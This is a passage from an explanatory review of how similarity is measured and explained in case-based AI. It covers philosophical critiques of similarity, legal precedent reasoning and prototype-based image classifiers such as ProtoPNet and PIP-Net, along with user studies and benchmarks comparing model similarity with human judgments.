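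Even a well-defined score may differ from human judgment. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine scores from the language model BERT understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after accounting for words with several meanings. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes a measure that gives a perfect score when the numbers in two embeddings have the same rank order. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9) would get a perfect score, but their cosine similarity is 0.92. Across 11 embedding models, Ai's measure matched people's ratings of how similar texts are in meaning better than cosine did.

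### How similar is similar enough?

Viewers can't tell from a distance of 1.84 or a similarity of 0.98 alone whether two cases are close. Hüllermeier points out that distances are hard to judge because they often have no fixed scale. Suppose a model puts an academic journal in category B, and the explanation is a similar journal that is also in B. The journal's manager may reply that the two journals differ enough for theirs to deserve an A. Showing the categories of several neighbours helps somewhat, since a mix of categories is a sign that the prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't answer the manager's objection.

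Hüllermeier proposes explaining the difference itself by an analogy between four cases. The program looks for journals a, b and c such that a differs from b in the same way as c differs from the manager's journal, d. If a and c are in category A and b is in B, the analogy suggests that d belongs in B too. When a and b differ only in that a publishes 100 more articles a year, the manager learns that a difference of 100 articles can change a journal's category.

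An analogy's score depends on how closely the gap between a and b matches the gap between c and d on each feature, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. If a and b have citation values of 0.50 and 0.30, and c and d have values of 0.45 and 0.27, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.18. They differ by 0.02, so the analogy scores 0.98 on that feature. Gaps in opposite directions score 0, and the overall score is the average across features. In a collection of 172 mathematics journals, Hüllermeier found an analogy scoring about 0.98 that explained why one journal was in category C instead of B.

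An analogy can use cases far from the new one, which helps when the case base has no close neighbour, but the viewer has to compare four cases instead of two. Hüllermeier calls the evidence anecdotal and did not test the explanations on users.

### Similar in what respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay, published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until one specifies in what respect. Any two things share some properties but not all.

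Counting shared properties does not show which objects are most alike. Suppose the universe contains only three objects, and a property is membership of some group of them. Any two objects then share exactly two properties: membership of the pair they form and of the group of all three. In a larger universe, the number of shared properties is greater but still the same for every pair. To say that some pairs are more alike than others, we have to decide which properties are important, and that depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owners by destination.

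Goodman thought the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once someone names the respect in which two things are similar. To say that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilos is just to say that both weigh 20 kilos. He wrote that "is similar to" functions "as little more than a blank to be filled" (quoted in Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993, *Respects for Similarity*). With distance in a learned space, the weights produced by training determine which respects count, and usually nobody can interpret those weights.

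Goodman's point also matters when a system shows several neighbours. He imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, three retrieved X-rays might each resemble the new one for a different reason, and a viewer who looked for a feature common to all of them would not find one.

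The psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether human similarity behaves like a distance at all. A distance is the same in both directions, and if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a can't be very far from c. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that people's judgments obey either rule. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. His alternative, the contrast model, represents each object as a set of features:

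S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumed that people judging how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so a's own features count more and α is larger than β.

Suppose North Korea and China share features with a total prominence of 6. North Korea's other features add up to 1. China is the more prominent country, and its other features add up to 5. Let θ be 1, α be 0.8 and β be 0.2.

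- North Korea to China: 6 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 4.2
- China to North Korea: 6 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

In Tversky's studies of Israeli students, 66 of 69 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. The average rating was higher when the more prominent country came second.

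The asymmetry in similarity ratings has turned out to be fragile. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students to rate pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale and found practically no difference between the two directions. When the list contained only countries and animals, the averages for countries were 5.48 and 5.39. They got asymmetric ratings only when they had the same people rate both directions. Tversky himself had accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, so symmetry is probably the least worrying assumption behind a distance measure.

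Changes with context are more troublesome. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria.

| Choices offered | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary. Tversky argued that people group the countries in front of them and give more weight to the features they group by. Poland and Hungary, both communist at the time, made politics stand out, while Norway and Sweden made geography stand out. Some of the reversal may have a simpler cause, since Norway probably took choices away from Sweden. Together the two got 40% of the choices, not far below the 49% Sweden got when Poland was in the set.

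Under either explanation, which item people pick depends on the other items shown. This matters for neutral support, which leaves the choice to the viewer. With three or more possible diagnoses, the picture shown for one could change how people choose between the others, even if all distances in the learned space stayed the same.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took Goodman's criticism seriously but thought psychologists could discover what determines the respects in which people compare things. They collected evidence that these respects vary in regular ways. People judged a raccoon and a snake much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets than when given no context. Physics novices sorted problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles. A radiologist and a patient may likewise disagree about which of two X-rays is the better match, even if both compare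 them carefully.

Medin and colleagues also argued that comparing two things helps to fix the respects in which we judge them similar. In one of their experiments, people listed the similarities and differences between pairs of drawings, some of which were ambiguous. According to Goldstone's later summary, people tended to interpret an ambiguous drawing to fit the one it was paired with. If the same happens with X-rays, a viewer who sees an earlier pneumonia case next to a new X-ray may read a faint, ambiguous shadow as pneumonia because of the pairing. An earlier case shown to justify a prediction could then help to create the resemblance that seems to confirm it.

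### Distances with adjustable weights

The main defence of using distances to measure similarity is that the weights on the dimensions can change with the respects in which things are compared. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances predict human judgments very well if each dimension's weight depends on the context, according to the summary in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026).

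Weighted Euclidean distance can reproduce the Austrian reversal. Suppose Austria differs from Sweden by 1 in politics and 3 in geography, and from Hungary by 3 in politics and 1 in geography. If politics has a weight of 4 and geography 1, Austria is 3.61 from Sweden and 6.08 from Hungary. Swapping the weights swaps the distances, so Hungary becomes the nearer country. This formula still can't produce asymmetric judgments, but the results of Aguilar and Medin suggest that this limitation matters little.

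Nosofsky's result shows that distance can still describe similarity, but it does not answer Goodman's question, because someone still has to supply the weights for each context. A learned space usually has one fixed set of weights. Born and colleagues calculated a new set from an additional context image, which improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices by up to 15%.

It would also help to tell the viewer which aspects of similarity contributed to a score. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method, to re-express embeddings along axes that are easier to interpret. The cosine similarity is then a sum with one term per axis. A score of 0.6 might consist of 0.4 from one axis and 0.2 from another, and if people can name what those axes stand for, the viewer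 can be told in words how the two items are similar.

### Comparing cases by factors

Legal case-based reasoning starts by naming the respects in which cases can be similar. HYPO, the program from Edwina Rissland's group, described trade secret disputes by factors, each of which favours one party. If a company sues a competitor for misusing its secret, the company's security measures are a factor for the plaintiff, while outsiders' ability to work out the secret by taking the product apart is a factor for the defendant.

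Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, illustrates HYPO with a new dispute and two precedents, Bryce and Robinson. In the new case, the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential. However, the plaintiff had disclosed information during negotiations, and the secret could be reverse-engineered.

1. The plaintiff cites Bryce, which the plaintiff won. There too, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew that the information was confidential.
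2. The defendant distinguishes Bryce, which means pointing out differences that weaken the comparison. In Bryce the defendant had agreed not to disclose the secret and the products were identical, and neither is true now. The present secret can also be reverse-engineered, unlike the one in Bryce.
3. The defendant then cites Robinson, which the defendant won and in which the plaintiff had also made disclosures during negotiations.
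4. The plaintiff distinguishes Robinson, where there were no security measures and the defendant did not know that the information was confidential.

HYPO left the decision open. John Horty and others later studied when a precedent settles a new case. Under the a fortiori rule (Latin for "with stronger reason"), a precedent won by one party requires a decision for the same party in a new case if the new case has every factor that favoured that party in the precedent and no additional factors against that party. Any remaining differences then make that party's case stronger than it was in the precedent.

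Bryce does not force a decision for the plaintiff, because the new case lacks two factors that favoured the plaintiff in Bryce and adds one that favours the defendant. Robinson doesn't force a decision for the defendant either, because the plaintiff has two factors in its favour that were absent in Robinson. The court may decide either way. Suppose instead that this defendant had also agreed not to disclose the secret and sold an identical product, and that nobody could reverse-engineer it. All the distinctions from Bryce would disappear, and the plaintiff would have to win.

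Unlike a distance, the rule can take account of whether a difference strengthens or weakens the argument for the same outcome. Suppose an earlier plaintiff won despite revealing a secret to 20 outsiders, and a new plaintiff revealed it to none. A lawyer would count that difference in the new plaintiff's favour, but it increases the distance between the two cases. Similarly, if a doctor diagnosed pneumonia from a small patch of haze on an X-ray, a much larger patch is a stronger reason for the same diagnosis, even though the two X-rays look less alike.

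Some researchers use this kind of reasoning to explain machine-learning models' predictions. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) treat a model's training data as precedents, so that they can use the theory of when precedents bind to describe how the model uses its data. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022), the program presents a training case, followed by a discussion of the relevant similarities and differences.

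Prakken gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. The program predicts that John will stay, because he recently visited the website, as did Maria, who stayed. Unlike Maria, John did not download software, but he downloaded a brochure, which also shows an interest in the products. He did not answer the last mailing, but he contacted the help desk, so he has kept in touch. The explanation names both differences, which a similarity score alone would hide, and so gives the viewer something to dispute.

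Precedents settle fewer cases than one might hope. Prakken reports an experiment with 15,843 decisions by the Dutch driving licence office on whether people were medically fit to drive. Each decision was described by 123 features, and a program used 80% of the decisions as precedents to predict the rest.

| How the program decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the most similar case | 92% |
| Follow precedents, otherwise answer "fit" | 70% |
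| Follow precedents, otherwise answer "unfit" | 64% |
| Follow precedents, otherwise copy the most similar case | 91% |

The three versions that follow precedents differ only in how they treat the cases that precedents leave open. Their accuracies imply that between about 48% and 66% of the test cases were open, so much of the 91% accuracy came from ordinary similarity. Prakken also warns that high accuracy is evidence of sound legal reasoning only if the program and the humans use the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way.

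Factor-based comparison needs features that have names and consistently favour one outcome. The Dutch office had such features, including eyesight and epileptic attacks, and Prakken notes that a program can use a model to learn which outcome each feature favours. A radiologist could describe an X-ray using features of this kind. The 512 numbers in a network's embedding are harder to use this way because they have no names, and a higher value of one number may not always favour the same diagnosis.

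## Image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples

A person can point to the matching parts of two bird photographs, even though neither comes with a list of named factors. Some neural networks make this kind of comparison as part of the prediction. They store parts of training images as prototypes, look for each one in a new image, and predict the class whose prototypes match best. The viewer can then see which part of the new image matched which prototype.

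### From whole digits to parts of birds

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* describes the first network of this family, which compares whole images. The network compresses the 784 brightness values of a handwritten digit into an embedding of 40 numbers, calculates the squared distance from that embedding to each of 15 learned prototypes, and predicts from a weighted sum of the distances. During training, one penalty pulls every prototype towards at least one training digit, and another pulls every training digit towards a prototype. A decoder turns the prototypes back into pictures that people can look at. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

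Decoders of this kind fail to produce realistic pictures when the training images are natural photographs, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares parts of images. They trained it on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that much of the later work also uses. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

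1. The network's early layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them, depending on the version) that describes one region of the picture.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can compare it with any cell. Every species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, the network calculates the distance to all 49 cells and converts each distance into a similarity score.
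4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the picture.
5. It multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by learned weights and adds them up separately for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The score in step 3 is

s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the straight-line distance and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. Chen and colleagues square the distance. Some later papers, including Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, write the formula without the square. The original paper gives no value for ε, so the scores below assume 0.0001.

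| Distance | Score with d² | Score with d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A close match at distance 0.1 therefore scores more than six times as much as a distant one at 1. Squaring the distance makes very close matches count for more in the total, without changing which cell best matches a prototype. For example, one match at 0.1 outweighs three at 0.6, whereas the three would outweigh it if the distance were not squared.

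In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If these were the only two prototypes and had those starting weights, the clay-colored sparrow's total would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow's would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

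### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the prototypes and the layers that produce the grid, while the weights in the final sum stay fixed. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, it adds a penalty when no cell of a photograph lies close to a prototype of the right species, and another when a cell lies close to a prototype of a wrong species.

Up to this point, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not have come from any real photograph. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest cell from any training photograph of the same species. The prototype is now the network's description of a piece of a real picture, so the program can display that piece. It stretches the grid of scores over the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of scores.

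Projection could make the network's predictions less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the right species has a large enough lead. The required lead is high, at nearly 14 points with ten prototypes per species.

In the last stage, only the weights in the final sum change. Chen and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network would rely less on the absence of one species' marks as evidence that a bird belongs to another. In the sparrow example, the totals would then be close to 3.954 and 1.447.

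Single ProtoPNets were 76.1% to 80.2% accurate, depending on the network that supplied the early layers. They were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and were more accurate in two of six comparisons. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%.

The prototypes take part in the prediction, so deleting one can change the answer, as deleting a stored gate could in the vote on hardware trojans. In this respect, ProtoPNet's explanations are more faithful than a twin system's. Chen and colleagues also infer that two parts with a high similarity score show a similar concept, but the formula guarantees only that the parts are close together in the learned space. They supported the inference with examples, such as a prototype whose closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. They found that the closest patches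 generally shared a concept, and that the exceptions were usually background patches, which they could remove.

### Fewer prototypes

A model with 2,000 prototypes has too many for a person to inspect when checking one prediction. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. At each branching point, the network checks the photograph for one prototype and turns right if it is present or left if it is absent. For example, a bird with a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye is classified as a scarlet tanager. The probability of turning right is e to the power −d, where d is the distance between the prototype and its match in the photograph, so a distance of 0.1 gives 90% and a distance of 1 gives 37%.

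During training, every photograph goes both ways at every branch, weighted by these probabilities. Afterwards the program can follow only the most probable path, which gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test photographs. A ProtoTree for the 200 species needed only about 202 prototypes in total and an average of 8.3 decisions per photograph. Its accuracy of 82.2% was higher than that of a single ProtoPNet, but it started from a larger base network already trained on photographs of plants and animals, so the tree may not be the reason for the improvement.

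The tree made some of the network's flaws visible. One branch separated gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Nauta and colleagues also noticed that it was not always clear why the model rated a patch as very similar to a prototype.

ProtoPool (2022) lets species share prototypes from a common pool. Zielinski (2023), one of its developers, explains that the network learns which prototypes belong to which species during training. ProtoPNet scores a match by the highest score in the grid, so a prototype of plain sky can score well by matching everywhere. ProtoPool instead uses the gap between the highest score and the average, which favours distinctive features over background. If a wing prototype scores 4 at its best position and 0.5 on average, the gap is 3.5, while a sky prototype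 with a best score of 4 and an average of 3 has a gap of only 1.

Sharing cut the number of prototypes in ProtoPool to 202, but each prediction can depend on many of them. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) kept only the ten strongest prototypes for each photograph and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ProtoPool's prediction stayed the same in only 12% of cases, and in 39% when they kept 100. A display of its ten best matches would therefore usually leave out much of what determined the answer. For ProtoPNet, relatively few of its 2,000 prototypes were enough to reproduce its decisions.

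### The head on the stomach

All these networks rely on the assumption that image patches separated by a small distance look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues stated this as an equivalence in which a ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They argued that ProtoPNet's explanations are understandable only if this holds, because otherwise people would have to make sense of the numbers in the grid. They then tested ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200 for failures in both directions.

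To find patches that a network scores as similar but people see as different, researchers started with a photograph in which the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They then used a search procedure to make changes to the picture, too slight for a person to notice, that lowered the prototype's score at the head and raised it somewhere else. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher score than it had originally given the head.

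They considered only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the change. A prediction can stay correct even when its explanation is this absurd, because ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's highest score but discards where in the picture it occurred. A head prototype that scores well anywhere in the picture therefore still adds to its species' score.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the manipulation on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each one, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another.

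For the opposite direction, they used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces in the picture. They compressed all the training photographs of 100 species, chosen at random from the 200. Something similar could happen by accident if a collection combined pictures from different sources. They then gave the network a compressed and an uncompressed version of the same test photograph. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply for the uncompressed one, and often different prototypes matched best.

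Accuracy fell too, which suggests that the networks had learned to use the compression traces to recognise species. The three networks scored between 80% and 82% on a test set compressed in the same way as the training photographs, but between 45% and 50% on the original test set. Only half the species differed between the two sets, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. A viewer could not have told from the explanation that compression mattered, because it showed only a bird's head next to a similar head.

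Hoffmann and colleagues consider the compression result more relevant in practice than the noise result, because real images differ in lighting, equipment and motion blur. They call the noise result not overly surprising, since researchers already knew that carefully calculated noise can mislead neural networks. Both experiments deliberately created the conditions for failure, so they show that the equivalence can fail, but not how often it does on ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues say that ProtoPNets usually produce understandable decisions, and they present their paper as a call for caution. They worry most about medical images, where people are less likely to notice a bad match than in pictures of birds.

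They also tried training the network on deliberately altered photographs. This cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach manipulation from 99.5% to 34.0% and from 93.0% to 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compression was easier to deal with. When they compressed random training photographs of all species, the scores became much steadier, though not completely stable, and accuracy on the original test set was between 76% and 78%.

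### What people see in the matches

User studies can measure how good the matches look to people under normal conditions. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 such studies with 50 online participants each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that instead highlight the important regions of an image. They used bird species and hid the names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

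In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Every prototype of every species has a best-matching cell, so ProtoPNet can always display matches for a wrong prediction, just as a system that searches for cases to justify an answer can always find one.

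In the harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with GradCAM, one of the highlighting methods. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations to make the tasks manageable, so these results may not apply to the full explanations.

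Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, a negative correlation would indicate agreement, and the correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between the model's similarity judgments and people's. Their evidence for ProtoPNet is weak, however, because the reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 imply that each correlation came from only about ten data points, too few to tell moderate agreement from none.

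Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for showing rectangles that can cover much more than the region the model matched. They outlined the matched regions precisely and asked simpler questions. In one experiment, online workers saw two prototypes and chose the one whose marked region would be a good reason for naming the subject. They could also answer "both" or "none". In another, workers saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched in a new picture, and chose those whose two regions showed the same thing. The pictures included birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families.

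| Model | Prototype acceptable by itself | Matched regions alike |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |

TesNet is a variant that trains the prototypes of each class to be as different from one another as possible. It had the best prototypes and matches, but even its matches convinced people less than half the time. Comparing the columns shows that people could see why a piece of a training picture might identify a bird, but usually could not see the same thing in the part of the new picture that the model had matched to it.

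Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to guess a model's prediction from its ten strongest matches. For ProtoPNet, people guessed correctly 96% of the time. But each match came with its class number and the model's relative confidence, so people could have counted the class numbers without looking at the pictures.

A smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes*, had similar results. It showed 15 people prototypes from 30 classes of everyday images, and they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class.

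*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a guessing game with the same people, who identified the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time but from ProtoTree's only 55% of the time.

### Where the match is

The outlined region can be misleading. Each layer of the network combines values from neighbouring areas, so by the last layer a cell in the 7 by 7 grid may depend on most of the picture. The program still stretches the grid over the photograph as if each cell described only the area beneath it. The display might therefore outline a beak when the score partly depends on the branch below the bird.

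In *This looks like what?*, a survey of these models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) call this spatial misalignment. They describe a benchmark that alters a picture's background and measures how much the prototypes' scores change. If the explanation outlines the beak and the score depends only on the beak, changing the background should make no difference. One remedy penalizes the model during training when hiding everything outside the outlined part changes the match. Another drops the outline and estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score.

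These remedies make the outlines show more accurately which regions the network compares, but they don't make the matched parts look more alike. Even when the outlines are exact, a network can rate a head as similar to a stomach.

### Making each prototype mean one thing

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, suspect that the mismatch with human vision comes from training on class labels. They give the example of cartoon scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. Earlier methods push pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype for both. The network would then place suns and dogs close together in its learned space, which would still let it predict happiness correctly.

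PIP-Net therefore starts training without labels. Training uses two altered versions of each photograph that still look similar to a person, and teaches the network to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. Each patch gets a list of probabilities, one per prototype, that add up to 1. The penalty for each pair of corresponding patches is the negative logarithm of the dot product of their lists. If both patches have the list (0.9, 0.1), the dot product is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If one has (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.18 and the penalty rises to 1.71. Another penalty stops the network from assigning every patch to one prototype.

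The network then starts learning to predict labels, with these penalties still applied. The weights that connect prototypes to classes can't be negative, and more than 99% of them are zero after training. If a picture contains no relevant prototype, every class scores close to zero and the model can abstain. A PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog pictures, mistook only 0.9% of car pictures for cats or dogs.

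Nauta and colleagues checked whether each prototype stands for one thing by using the body parts people had marked in the CUB-200 photographs. They took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and calculated the prototype's purity, the share of those patches that contained the same body part.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
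| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

ResNet and ConvNeXt are the base networks that supply the early layers. The other purity figures come from ResNet versions, so the fair comparison is 0.65 with 0.46, and the further rise to 0.93 comes from the newer base network, ConvNeXt. Purity scores also can't fully replace asking people. A prototype that grouped red throats with white throats would get a perfect score, even though a birdwatcher would see them as different. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear meaning, and proposes adapting the prototypes to each user.

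### Saying what the parts have in common

Even a good match doesn't answer Goodman's question of in what respect two things are similar. A red, rounded chest might match a prototype for its colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how important such characteristics were to a match by changing one of them in the picture, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. Because this tests the model itself, the explanation can be faithful as well as helpful.

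Another reply is to show several patches for each prototype. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example with a bird, the brown thrasher, where a single patch is ambiguous but a group of patches makes the shared pattern clearer. The viewer still has to work out what the patches share, and the patches, like Goodman's three discs, may have no feature common to all of them.

LucidPPN, published in 2025, processes colour separately from shape and texture, so its explanations can show how much colour contributed and how much shape and texture contributed together. In its developers' user study, participants identified the correct class more accurately with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's. The separation also showed that colour hardly matters for recognising car models, which is desirable because the same model comes in many colours.

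Elhadri and colleagues suggest tying prototypes to concepts that people can name by combining them with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features and then use them to predict the class. A prototype could then carry a label such as "hooked beak", but people would have to annotate at least some images. A language model that can process images could write the descriptions more cheaply, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that it would describe what the language model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used.

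Researchers are also still seeking clearer concepts from methods that don't use annotations. In 2025, seven years after ProtoPNet, prototypes still usually focused on repetitive and redundant concepts, according to Zhu, Fan and colleagues. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, they address this problem by averaging a cluster of similar patches to form each prototype.

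### Use outside bird recognition

Elhadri and colleagues selected 53 papers on these models, published between 2019 and 2025, from 1,395 that cite ProtoPNet. The yearly number rose until 2023 and then declined. They conclude that the models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after training. Accuracy is often lower, training is complicated, and retraining on the same data can produce different prototypes. Researchers have not agreed how to measure the quality of the explanations and rarely test them with experts on real tasks, mainly because of the cost.

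Of the 53 papers, 42 deal with images, most often with telling apart many similar classes. Medical images are harder, partly because the models usually work with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels. In one encouraging result, a PIP-Net trained on ankle X-rays learned prototypes that corresponded to recognised types of fracture.

On photographs of skin lesions, PIP-Net learned some prototypes that matched the lesions and others that matched coloured patches, which appeared in the training images only next to benign lesions. A person would see the same similarity between pictures that match a patch prototype, but that similarity is unrelated to the disease. Unlike traces of JPEG compression, the patches are easy to see, so someone who inspects the prototypes can catch the mistake before the model is used on patients.

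## Testing whether the model's similarity agrees with people's

The user studies of bird prototypes asked people to rate matches that a particular model had picked. To compare many models, researchers can instead collect people's judgments of which things are alike and check how often the distances in each model's learned space match those judgments. They can reuse the same judgments to test a new model without recruiting more people.

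### Triplets and ratings

In a two-alternative choice, a person sees a reference item and two candidates and picks the candidate that is more like the reference. The model's answer is the candidate closer to the reference in its learned space. Viewers make the same kind of choice when they receive neutral support with two possible diagnoses, so this protocol tests fairly directly whether they will favour the case that the model rates as closer.

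In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This choice is a triplet judgment. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that numerical similarity ratings work only if everyone interprets the scale the same way, and that choosing among three pictures avoids this problem.

In expert rating, a program retrieves cases for a query, and specialists score how similar each one is to the query. This tests the cases that a user would see, but specialists have to repeat the work for every new program.

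Muttenthaler and colleagues mention a knife, a table and a candelabra as an ambiguous odd-one-out triplet. Suppose a model's embeddings give these cosine similarities:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Item left out |
|---|---|---|
| Knife and table | 0.31 | Candelabra |
| Knife and candelabra | **0.44** | **Table** |
| Table and candelabra | 0.38 | Knife |

The knife and the candelabra are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is the table. The trial counts as agreement only if the person also picked the table. The score is the share of trials that count as agreement. A narrow lead in similarity, such as 0.44 over 0.43, would count as much as a wide one.

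### Chance and the human ceiling

Random guessing agrees with people on a third of odd-one-out trials and on half of two-alternative choices. A model can do slightly better without using the pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used a sample of 500 triplets in which always choosing the picture in one particular position would have agreed with people 39% of the time, because people's choice happened to be in that position more often than in the others.

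The highest score a model can reach is below 100% when people disagree among themselves. Suppose 25 people judge the knife, table and candelabra, and 15 choose the table, eight the knife and two the candelabra. A model that answers "table" agrees with 60% of them, which is the highest possible score for this triplet. The human ceiling is the average of these highest possible scores over many triplets.

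Much of the research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, who were shown three of these objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers who gathered the answers collected 25 for each of 1,000 triplets to measure how often people agree. Because people often disagree, even the best model could be expected to match only about 67% of individual answers.

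The ceiling depends on what counts as a match. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports "human consensus", the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. For the example above, this is 0.60² + 0.32² + 0.08², or about 47%. A model that always gives the most popular answer would score 60%, so exceeding human consensus doesn't require superhuman insight. Athreya and Malladi compared models' answers with the most popular human answer instead of each individual's, and used a ceiling of 86.3%, based on how consistently people repeat that popular choice.

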